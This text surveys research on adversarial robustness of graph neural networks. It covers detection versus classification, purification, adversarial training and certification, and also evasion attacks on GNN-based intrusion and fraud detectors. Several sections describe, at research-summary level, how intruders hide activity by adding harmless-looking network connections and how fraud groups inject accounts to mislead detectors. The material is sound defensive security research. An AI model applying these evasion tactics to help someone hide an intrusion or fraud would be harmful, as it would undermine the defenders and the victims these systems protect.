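Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, its label is right, because $\hat x$ is well within distance $\varepsilon$. If $f$ refuses, the search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is in range and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far that can be from $x$:

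$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

Any label that $f$ returns within this distance is $y$, so $g$ classifies the input correctly. The classifier's error rate against attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$ is therefore no higher than the detector's robust risk at $\varepsilon$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors can correct one.

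For images, the search in step 2 is usually impractical. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because $g$ needs no more training data than $f$, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but it is hard to carry this accuracy over to new attacked images.

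### Two flips detected, one corrected

For edge edits, the distance between two graphs is the number of node pairs that have an edge in one graph but not in the other. Tramèr's theorem then implies that a detector that is reliable against any two edits can be turned into a classifier that is correct under any single edit.

For example, suppose again that the model refuses between 0.4 and 0.6, and that no node scores below 0.1. Two flips cannot lower the average at $v$ below 0.43, so the model either answers A or refuses, which makes it a reliable detector for $v$ up to distance 2.

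If the attacker adds one link to a node that scores 0.1, the average is 0.525 and the model rejects the input. The classifier then tries every graph one flip away from the attacked graph. Deleting the false link restores the average of 0.67, and the model outputs A. No candidate can produce B, because every candidate is at most two flips from the original graph.

If the attacker adds a second such link, the average is 0.44 and the model still refuses, so the detector works. But the classifier fails, because deleting the real link to the neighbour that scores 0.8 lowers the average to 0.35, which gives the answer B, and no graph one flip away gives A.

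The search is more practical for graphs than for images when the distance is small. A computer could check all 3.1 million single flips in the main part of Cora, but it could hardly check the trillions of pairs. Flips come in whole numbers, so half of an odd distance rounds down. Detecting three flips implies correcting only one, and detecting one flip implies correcting none, so a detector could reliably catch single false edges without implying that any robust classifier exists.

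The proof rests on assumptions that detectors for graphs do not always meet:

- **Deletions as well as insertions.** To undo an insertion, the classifier has to try deletions, and some of the graphs it tries will lack a real edge. A detector that is reliable only against insertions guarantees nothing about these. Edge scorers, which cannot see deleted edges, have this limitation.
- **A true distance.** Many targeted attacks have a budget that depends on the target's number of links, which the attack itself changes. Such a budget does not define a distance. Tramèr notes a similar problem for patches stuck onto images, whose usual measure of size violates the triangle inequality.
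- **A stable correct label.** If two flips turn a genuine member of class A into a genuine member of class B, no detector can accept both nodes with the right labels and also be robust at that distance. In the synthetic graphs of Gosch and colleagues, two added links changed the correct label of about a quarter of the nodes.
- **A fixed model.** In a poisoning attack, the altered graph also changes the model. The theorem still applies if $f$ stands for training and prediction together, but the classifier then has to train a new model for each of the 3.1 million candidates.

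### Checking claims of near-perfect detection

The theorem gives a way to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. If its error rates hold against the worst possible attack, then

$$\text{robust risk} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error rate on clean inputs}.$$

One image detector in Tramèr's survey had a clean error rate of 5%, a false-alarm rate of up to 20% and a miss rate of up to 19%. These rates imply a classifier that is at least 56% accurate at half the distance, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Of the 14 detectors in the survey, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, although none of their designers had claimed such an advance. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

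A similar calculation is possible for graphs. Suppose someone claims that a detector for a GCN on Cora-ML has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate against any attack that changes up to 20% of the edges. With a clean accuracy of 81%, this would imply that there is a classifier at least 71% accurate when an attacker changes 10% of the edges. In tests of the evolutionary attack EvA, a GCN trained to withstand attacks was only 49% accurate with 10% of the edges changed. The settings may not match exactly, but the gap is large enough that the claim would need very strong evidence.

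A high AUROC does not contradict the theorem, because AUROC measures average performance against the attacks in the test. A detector that misses only 31 of the 3.1 million possible single flips in Cora would catch a random flip 99.999% of the time. But if even one of those 31 changes the label of $v$, the detector is not robust on $v$, because the attacker can choose that flip.

The AUROC also does not set a threshold, so it gives no error rates for the formula. If the scores of clean and attacked items follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 means the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 24%. With other distributions, the sum could be higher or lower. DETECTA's average AUROC of 0.85 therefore does not imply a breakthrough in classification, but it is also little guide to how well DETECTA would detect an attacker who is free to choose the attack.

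Proven results fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and a detector had a proven accuracy of 37% under changes up to twice as large.

### Purification and the 2026 benchmark

Purification acts on suspicious edges to improve predictions, without waiting for a person to investigate. GNNGuard does this inside the model. At each layer, it compares the representations of connected nodes, drops edges between nodes that are too dissimilar, and weights the remaining edges by similarity.

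In a simplified version for $v$, each link's weight could be 1 minus the difference between the two scores. The real neighbours then have weights of 0.8 and 1, and the false ones have weights of 0.5. The average after the attack rises from 0.44 to

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.8\cdot 0.8 + 1\cdot 0.6 + 0.5\cdot 0.1 + 0.5\cdot 0.1}{1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 0.51,$$

and the answer is A again, though only just. A wrong judgement also costs less here than with deletion, because a real link with a low weight still contributes something.

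The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues tested eight defences (nine by another count in the paper), including GNNGuard, against seven attacks on six graphs. The table shows the share of targets on Cora that each attack got misclassified by changing one edge at prediction time.

| Attack | Undefended GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND (simple baseline) | 13.2% | 6.3% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 8.4% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 6.7% |
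| GOttack | 28.5% | 8.4% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 6.8% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 6.8% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 8.1% |

The baseline L¹D-RND picks edges by simple rules based on degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. The six published attacks were about 2 to 2.4 times as effective as L¹D-RND against the undefended GCN, but GNNGuard removed nearly all of their advantage. The remaining differences between attacks are too small to be meaningful because GNNGuard's results typically varied by three to five percentage points between runs. When the attacker changed the edge before training, GNNGuard's error rates on the targets were slightly higher, at 7% to 10%.

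These percentages also depend on the choice of targets. Each run used ten nodes with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten that the model classified most confidently, ten that it only just classified correctly, and ten chosen at random. If an attack succeeded on all ten borderline nodes but only 10% of the other 40, its success rate would be 28%. On a random sample of nodes, it might be closer to 10%. The rates are useful for comparing defences on the same targets, but not for estimating how many accounts in a network an attacker could target successfully.

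On heterophilic graphs, GNNGuard's results can be misleadingly good. It removed every edge from Chameleon, so no attack on the edges could have any effect, and the error rate on the targets was zero for all seven attacks. RUNG, a defence that changes how the model combines neighbours, did much better on heterophilic graphs, and this problem was not reported for it. On Squirrel, it reduced the success rate of a one-edge FGA attack from 62% to 2% at prediction time. When the attack came before training, the rate fell less, from 64% to 21%.

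Ngo and colleagues left fully adaptive attacks out of their benchmark because they assumed that neither attacker nor defender knows the other's method. They included a version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes against the defended model, but its results differed only slightly from the ordinary version's. Unlike the attacks by Mujkanovic and colleagues, this version was not designed to exploit a particular defence's weak point. The low error rates for GNNGuard therefore apply to attackers who do not expect it.

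In 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues, in *TopFeaRe*, addressed another problem with purification, when to stop deleting edges. Their method scores each edge by a weighted sum of two similarities, one between the features of its ends and one between the sets of nodes within two steps of each end. It deletes the lowest-scoring edges first. After each deletion, it recalculates two measures of how strongly the nodes are connected and puts the edge back if the deletion weakened the connection. The rule comes from an analogy with physical systems that return to a stable state after a disturbance.

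On Citeseer, Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 72.1% to 45.6% by changing 25% of the edges, and purifying the attacked graph raised it to 66.5%. Purifying the clean graph did not reduce accuracy, which was 72.3%. Because the method deletes edges from clean graphs as well as attacked ones, a deletion is not evidence of an attack.

Fan and colleagues criticise earlier filters for relying on preset thresholds, but their own stopping rule needs a preset ratio, which the pseudocode describes as the rate of the attack. A defender would not normally know this rate. The four attacks in the main tests were not designed to evade the method, and one of them, Nettack, hardly worked. Five changes by Nettack lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy on Citeseer only from 83.4% to 83.0%, whereas Ngo and colleagues found that the same number could mislead 70% of the targets.

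### Training for the worst case

Adversarial training does not look for the attacker's changes. It adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that even the most harmful change within a limit does little damage. For changes to the features, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert \Delta X\rVert \le \delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(A, X+\Delta X),\,y\big),$$

where $\Delta X$ is the change to the feature matrix and $L$ the training loss. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model. Repeating it at every training step is expensive, and if the search finds only weak attacks, the model learns to withstand only those.

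Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, replace the search with a formula. They remove the ReLU steps from a GCN, which makes the output depend linearly on the features, and solve for the change that shifts the output the most. The best change for node $i$ is

$$\Delta X_i \propto \sqrt{\tilde d_i}\; w_1,$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is again the node's number of edges and $w_1$ is the direction in feature space to which the model's combined weights respond most strongly. The graph determines how much each node changes and the weights determine the direction, hence the "separation" in the title.

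Their training method, SepAT, adds and subtracts this change at each step and penalises the model if its output moves. Simply shrinking the weights would not help, because it would reduce the gaps between class scores by the same factor as the damage.

| Graph | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, SepAT | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
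| Citeseer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| Pubmed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

SepAT helped considerably on Cora and Citeseer, but accuracy under attack was about half its clean value or less. The "worst case" in these tests is only the more harmful of adding or subtracting the same change to the features. Mafi and colleagues did not test attacks that move the features in other directions or change edges.

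This attack would be far easier to detect than to withstand on a graph like Cora. The formula changes nearly every feature by a fraction, but real entries are all 0 or 1, so checking for other values would expose the attack immediately. To pass that check, the attacker would have to round the changes so that each entry either flips between 0 and 1 or stays the same. SepAT does not flag the attack, so an owner who relied on it alone would see only a loss of accuracy, and only if they had labels to measure it.

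### Certificates

A robustness certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can change the classification, so there is no need to search for one. An older method, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a vote. Suppose each copy keeps a random fifth of the edges. Any one edge then appears in 20% of the copies, so adding or deleting it can change at most 20% of the votes. If class A has 75% of the votes, it keeps at least 55%. Two changed edges can affect up to 36% of the copies, which could leave A with 39%, less than a majority, so the certificate covers only one change. The vote shares are estimated from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

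*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) removed this element of chance. Its method, PGNNCert, hashes the names of each edge's two nodes to assign the edge to one of 50 subgraphs. It trains a separate model on each subgraph and takes a majority vote. If the attacker adds or deletes an edge before training, only one subgraph changes, so at most one of the 50 models changes.

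Each changed model can take a vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the two classes have $n_a$ and $n_b$ votes, the prediction is safe against any

$$P = \Big\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - t}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 35 votes to 15, the certificate covers ten changes, or nine if the runner-up wins ties. Even a unanimous vote covers no more than 25. The proof also requires that training twice on the same subgraph gives the same model, so the owner has to fix any randomness in training.

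An injected node with many links could change many subgraphs at once. A second version of PGNNCert therefore groups links by the node that sends the message, so an injected node affects only one model, however many links it has. But each changed link between existing nodes can then affect two models.

Splitting the graph reduces accuracy. On Cora-ML, a GCN was 73% accurate when trained normally and 68% accurate with PGNNCert. The owner also has to train 50 models instead of one. Cora-ML has about 8,000 edges, so 25 changes correspond to an attack rate of 0.3%, far below the 5% or more common in tests of global attacks. But 25 changes is a lot for an attack on a single account.

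Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, and actual attacks may do much less harm than it allows. With 60 subgraphs, Li and colleagues guaranteed 58.8% accuracy on Cora-ML against any 25 changes. When Metattack made 40 changes, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%.

A defender can check the robustness of an existing model instead of building a new one that is easy to certify. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents Roblight, which determines whether any set of edge changes within a budget alters a given prediction. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

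Roblight first treats every edge that the attacker may change as unknown, and calculates the lowest and highest values that each node's representation could take. If the predicted class wins even in the least favourable case, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, Roblight picks one unknown edge and examines the cases where it is present and absent separately. It repeats this until it finds a successful attack or rules out all of them.

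Suppose the attacker may delete either or both of the links from $v$ to its two real neighbours. The average then lies between 0.6 and 0.7 whatever the attacker does. These two limits cover all four possibilities, so there is no need to test each one.

In tests on Cora with a four-layer network that sums the values of each node's neighbours, Roblight solved 10,826 of 10,832 cases within five minutes each, and the best earlier tool for the same task solved 8,122. For most nodes, Roblight could also calculate the largest number of changes guaranteed to leave the prediction the same. Of the 2,708 predictions in Cora, 1,447 stayed the same under any number of deletions, while a single deletion could change each of another 580.

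The tests on node classification covered only edge deletions, although attackers mostly insert edges. Testing only deletions probably explains why so many predictions were completely safe, because the edges were directed and a node with no incoming edges has nothing to delete. Lu and colleagues tested insertions only on small graphs such as molecules, which have far fewer pairs of nodes to consider.

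### Refusing when the proof fails

A certificate can also serve as a detector. Tramèr proves a reverse theorem: a classifier that is correct under one flip can be turned into a detector that is reliable against two. The detector checks every graph one flip away from the one it received. It rejects the input if any of them would get a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

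To see why this works, suppose the attacker has made two flips. Undoing one of them gives a halfway graph, which is one flip from both the original and the received graph. The classifier labels the halfway graph correctly because it is only one flip from the original. If the detector returns an answer, the received graph has the same label as the halfway graph, so the answer is correct.

However, the detector also refuses many unattacked nodes. On Cora, a system that refused whenever one deletion could change the prediction would refuse the 580 nodes above, or 21% of the total, even with no attack. The theorem also requires checking insertions, which could only increase that share.

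A refusal to certify a prediction means that the prediction is fragile, which can be true without an attack. A successful certificate establishes that every graph differing from the received one by no more than the attack budget gives the same prediction. If the attacker stayed within the budget, the original graph is one of these, so the attack cannot have changed the prediction. The defender can then use the prediction, even though the certificate does not show whether the graph was attacked.

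The table shows a certificate for two edge changes applied to four versions of $v$, whose correct class is A. False neighbours score 0.1, the lowest score of any node, and real neighbours score at most 0.8.

| Links of $v$ | Average | Answer | Certificate | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real | 0.67 | A | Fails | No |
| Ten real | 0.67 | A | Holds | No |
| Ten real, two false | 0.58 | A | Holds | Yes |
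| Two real, five false | 0.31 | B | Holds | Yes |

In the last row, the attacker has exceeded the budget and added enough false links to make a wrong prediction as stable as a right one. The certificate is still valid, because no two changes to the received graph would alter the prediction. A victim detector might still flag this node, because the variance between its neighbours' scores is 0.076, up from 0.01 before the attack.

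## Attacks on fraud and intrusion detection systems

Banks and network operators also use GNNs to look for attackers. The GNN classifies connections, payments or accounts as harmless or malicious, while a separate check looks for signs that somebody has arranged the graph to mislead the GNN. Suppose a criminal has taken over a machine in a company's network and scans the other machines for weaknesses. The GNN should flag the scan. If the criminal also opens harmless-looking connections to hide the scan from the GNN, the check should flag those connections.

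Most security studies test only the GNN, but *On adversarial attack detection in intrusion detection system with graph neural network* (2026) uses a GNN to detect adversarial attacks. Its method, AEDGNN, learns without labels how each part of the traffic graph relates to the whole. On CIC-IDS2018, a public traffic dataset, AEDGNN was 26% to 59% more accurate than classic machine-learning models on traffic that an attacker had altered, and up to 1.5% more accurate on normal traffic. The test used traditional evasion attacks, so it gives little evidence of how well AEDGNN would withstand an attacker who adds connections to mislead its own GNN.

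### What a real attacker can change

*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) describes how an intruder in a company network can change the graph that a detector sees. One program, the flow exporter, writes a short record, called a flow, of each exchange between two machines. Another program turns the flows into a graph with machines as nodes and flows as edges. Intruders rarely control either program, so they usually can't delete flows, but they can easily add them because a single packet is enough to create one. Contacting a machine that is not yet in the graph also adds a node.

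Intruders can also add flows only where they have access. If $A_{uv}$ counts the flows from machine $u$ to machine $v$, and $C$ is the set of machines under the intruder's control, the altered graph has to satisfy

$$A'_{uv} \ge A_{uv}, \qquad A'_{uv} = A_{uv}\ \text{ if } u \notin C.$$

An intruder could get around the second condition by forging a sender's address, but many networks block forged addresses. In a network of 10,000 machines, an intruder who controls one machine can choose among 9,999 destinations for a new connection. An attacker who could link any two machines would have about 50 million pairs to choose from.

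Attackers can often evade detection just by adding connections, because harmless connections can lower a machine's average suspicion, as the false links in the worked example lowered the average at $v$. In most of the experiments by Venturi and colleagues, adding one connection from each compromised machine drastically reduced detection. The same GNNs resisted changes to the flows' features better than classic models did.

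These limits change what an attack budget means. A handful of connections is a negligible share of the millions in a company's logs, so the attack rate is not very informative. The intruder's main concern is the risk that an added connection attracts attention. Because intruders can seldom delete connections, it matters less here that edge detectors cannot detect deletions, and a certificate that covers only deletions offers little protection.

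Budgets also depend on how the system builds its graph. Some systems make each flow a node and link two flows if they share a machine. If a compromised machine already has 50 flows, one new flow counts as an injected node with at least 50 edges.

*GIANT* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that does not depend on how the detection system builds its graph. The attack leaves existing traffic unchanged and adds new flows in two steps. It first chooses which machines to connect, then adjusts the new flows' features to do damage without standing out. It worked against several detectors on datasets from connected devices and cloud services. Defenders should therefore expect attackers to choose connections carefully, rather than at random as in many earlier tests.

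### How few connections hide an intrusion

In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated five graph-based intrusion detectors and attacked three of them: VGRNN, EULER and ARGUS. These models learn what normal traffic looks like and flag connections that seem improbable. The attacker had full knowledge of each model and used other researchers' method for hiding suspicious access to health records. An attack counted as successful only if the detector classified both the malicious event and every connection added to hide it as normal.

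The table shows the share of attack events that went undetected. LANL contains logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and OpTC comes from a US defence research programme. The third dataset combines real traffic from an unnamed company with simulated attacks.

| Dataset and model | No added connections | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANL, VGRNN | 12% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
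| LANL, EULER | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LANL, ARGUS | 18% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| OpTC, VGRNN | 0% | 0% | 24% | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| OpTC, EULER | 3% | 38% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpTC, ARGUS | 2% | 20% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Company, VGRNN | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Company, EULER | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Company, ARGUS | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 13% | 21% |

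Wang and colleagues write that two added connections hid every attack event on LANL, but their results for VGRNN show that it took five.

The attack mostly failed on the company's traffic, even though the models were inaccurate there. They wrongly flagged between 6.5% and 26% of normal edges, and at most about 5% of the edges they flagged contained an attack. The attack failed because the connections that would have hidden it best looked so unusual that the models classified them as attacks too, while connections that passed as normal hid almost nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that a less accurate model can be harder to evade. A model that flags everything is impossible to evade, but it is also useless.

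Defenders cannot always detect covering connections this way. On LANL and OpTC, the added connections nearly always passed as normal.

### The cost of false alarms

ARGUS raised too many false alarms on the company's traffic for a security team to check. In a test covering about the last four hours of one day, it detected 528 events from a simulated attack modelled on the hacking group Sandworm and wrongly flagged 1,529,202 normal events. At ten seconds per alarm, checking them all would take an analyst more than 4,200 hours.

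The test also used only a small sample of the company's network, about the size of the LANL dataset (17,649 machines), although the company's traffic involved about 600,000 machines in a single day. Even the most efficient models could handle no more than about 70,000 machines on a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory.

Another model, PIKACHU, had lower false-alarm rates (0.2% to 6.7%), but its standard procedure sets the alarm threshold using the true labels of the test data, which an operator would not have. It also discarded much of the normal traffic beforehand to save memory. EULER and ARGUS set their thresholds from a random 5% of earlier traffic. Wang and colleagues found that this made the thresholds vary considerably between runs, so the same covering connection might trigger an alarm in one run but not in another.

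### Training on altered traffic

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, used adversarial training to harden E-GraphSAGE, a GNN that classifies network flows. They trained one model for each of 13 threats, using traffic from infected office computers (CTU-13) and from connected devices (TON-IoT). They tested three attacks, which added at most 20 harmless connections from compromised machines, at most 20 malicious ones, or at most 1,000 new nodes.

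Adding harmless connections lowered detection the most in nearly all cases. Adding malicious ones lowered it at first, but larger numbers often raised it again because they formed a recognisable pattern. New nodes made a difference only when there were more than 100 of them. These nodes weren't optimised to mislead the model, so the result doesn't show that node injection is harmless in general.

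Galli and colleagues harden a model by first training it on ordinary traffic. They then copy some harmless flows, move the copies to machines with very few connections, and continue training with the copies included, adding more over time. The defender doesn't need to know which machines an intruder controls.

The largest gain was for a botnet called Menti. When the attacker added harmless connections, the ordinary model's detection rate averaged 2.7%, compared with 92.6% for the hardened model. This average must exclude the case without an attack, in which the ordinary model found every malicious flow. Since the average covers five attack sizes, even the smallest attack must have cut the ordinary model's detection rate to at most 13.5% (five times 2.7%).

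Without an attack, hardening barely changed average performance. The mean F1 score rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on TON-IoT. For Virut, another botnet, the hardened model found 94.4% of malicious flows instead of 91.3%, but the published precision figures imply that false alarms rose from about 130 to 340 among some 64,700 harmless flows. The test data contained one malicious flow for every ten harmless ones. If the ratio were one to 10,000, fewer than 2% of the hardened model's alarms would be correct.

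The attackers in these tests chose their destinations at random, and the training examples resembled the most damaging attack. Galli and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the hardening or one who selected connections as carefully as GIANT does.

A hardened model, like other tolerant models, doesn't show that somebody tried to hide the malicious flow. Purification would flag suspicious connections, but the added connections here really took place, so an operator who deletes them should keep a copy as evidence.

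### Graphs of activity inside a computer

Some intrusion detectors analyze a provenance graph, which records activity on a computer. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its edges are events such as a process reading a file. An intruder can disguise a malicious process by having it also do many ordinary things.

Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed *MirGuard* to resist this. It trains on altered versions of the same graph and learns to give them similar representations. The alterations follow rules about what a computer can do. For example, a process may read a file or start another process, but a file can't contact the network by itself. MirGuard groups the representations of normal activity into clusters and raises an alarm when new activity is too far from every cluster.

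The table compares MirGuard with three earlier detectors under an attack that links malicious nodes to harmless ones. The numbers are AUROCs.

| Share of the graph changed | Threatrace | MAGIC | FLASH | MirGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

MirGuard also did better on F1 score. With half the graph changed, it scored 0.887 and FLASH scored 0.657. The published F1 scores for Threatrace and MAGIC, 0.489 and 0.533, are slightly higher than their precision values allow, so the AUROCs are a safer comparison.

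The attack also produced more false alarms. FLASH's precision fell from 95% to 59% when half the graph had changed, and MirGuard's fell from 98% to 86%. An intruder could use this to keep analysts busy with harmless processes.

Sang and colleagues acknowledge that changes on this scale are difficult in practice and leave traces. They define the attack rate as a share of the whole graph, so a 10% attack on their CADETS dataset, which has 1.6 million nodes and 3.3 million edges, would need at least 160,000 changes. They assume that the computer's logs are intact, and they did not test an intruder who knows how MirGuard works. A small, carefully chosen set of actions might therefore be a greater threat than the attacks in the table.

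### Groups of fraudsters

Fraudsters often work together, so one new account can help several members of a group. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated groups that add nodes to make a GNN classify all their existing fraudulent nodes as harmless. Their attack, MonTi, chooses the features and links of all the new nodes together. The attacker sees the whole graph and some of the labels, and uses their own GCN to plan the attack.

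The targets were three GNNs designed to detect fraud: CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA. The table shows the share of fraudulent nodes that they classified as harmless before and after the attack.

| Type of fraud | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Spam reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
| Medical insurance claims | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

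The detectors missed many frauds even before the attack. GAGA was the hardest to mislead on news and reviews, but the easiest on insurance claims. The attack affected CARE-GNN and PC-GNN least in the insurance data, although the budget there allowed more new nodes relative to the size of the group's neighbourhood. Insurance is probably also the hardest to attack in practice, because a false claim may require a false diagnosis, and fraudsters can't normally see an insurer's graph.

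The attack did more harm when the group had more connections. On the news data, the share of fakes that GAGA missed rose from 16% to 28% when the group and its direct neighbours totalled at most ten nodes, and from 29% to 56% when they totalled more than 1,000. Part of this difference comes from the attack budget, which allowed only one new node for the smallest groups and more for larger ones.

The attack also worked without invented features. When Choi and colleagues gave the new nodes the features of randomly chosen real articles, CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the fakes. A check for unrealistic features would not have flagged these nodes.

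Choi and colleagues suggest looking for neighbourhoods that split into distinct groups, but did not test this or any other defence. Most victim detectors use the same signal, but it may work poorly here because fraudsters often link to honest users anyway, so a divided neighbourhood is normal. A more specific sign might be several suspicious accounts acquiring the same new neighbours within a short time.

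### Payments that run in parallel

Merging all payments between two accounts into a single edge makes ten payments look the same as one and discards their separate amounts and dates. These details can help reveal smurfing, in which launderers split a large sum into many small transfers, often to different accounts, to stay below reporting thresholds. The model that Heijmans attacked therefore treats every payment as a separate edge. Because nobody can erase a settled payment from a bank's records, the attack redirects future payments without changing their sender.

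Redirecting 10% of payments hurt the model's detection of some patterns far more than others. For rings of five or six payments, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from nearly 100% to below 65%. It stayed near 100% for accounts that send many payments, because the attack can't change how many payments an account sends.

Adversarial training raised average performance across all patterns under this attack from 80% to about 88%, while performance on unaltered graphs stayed near 99%. Training against an attack that redirected just 0.5% of payments gave most of the benefit.

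These results may overstate how much laundering the attack would hide. The label in this synthetic benchmark records whether an account is part of a pattern such as a ring. Redirecting a payment can break the ring, which makes "no ring" the correct prediction. But the attack's objective uses the original labels, so it counts that prediction as an error. A hardened model that still predicts a ring would be over-robust in the sense of Gosch and colleagues.

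Breaking the ring could also stop the criminal from getting the money back. Venturi and colleagues avoid this problem by adding connections, which leaves the original malicious ones working. A comparable attack on a bank would keep the laundering payments and add others around them. The attacker in the thesis also knows the model completely and can redirect anyone's payments, whereas a real launderer controls only certain accounts.

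### Evidence from systems in use

There appears to be no public record of anyone deliberately misleading a GNN in use at a bank, online platform or company. Heijmans mentions a deployed financial-crime system that uses rings and similar payment patterns as features, but doesn't mention an attack on it. Smurfing shows that criminals adapt to fixed reporting rules, but not that they mislead GNNs. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one raises no alarm to investigate and companies have little reason to publish their failures.

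Laboratory datasets show how many alarms a model raises, but not how long analysts take to resolve them or how quickly analysts start to ignore a system that is usually wrong. The 1.5 million false alarms from ARGUS might have a few common causes, so that an analyst could dismiss many of them together, or they might need thousands of separate decisions.

In laboratory datasets, every event has a label that is available immediately. A bank, by contrast, may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when a customer complains weeks later, and it may never learn about some frauds. In the meantime, it can't measure how many attacks its model misses or tell whether a fall in alarms means less fraud or better-hidden fraud.

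Missing labels can also weaken the next version of the model. Galli and colleagues assume that the defender trains on past attacks that raised an alarm and were then confirmed by an investigation. An attack that evaded the model would not be among these attacks. If the operator treats all other traffic as harmless, the missed attack enters the next training set as an example of normal behaviour, together with the connections that concealed it.
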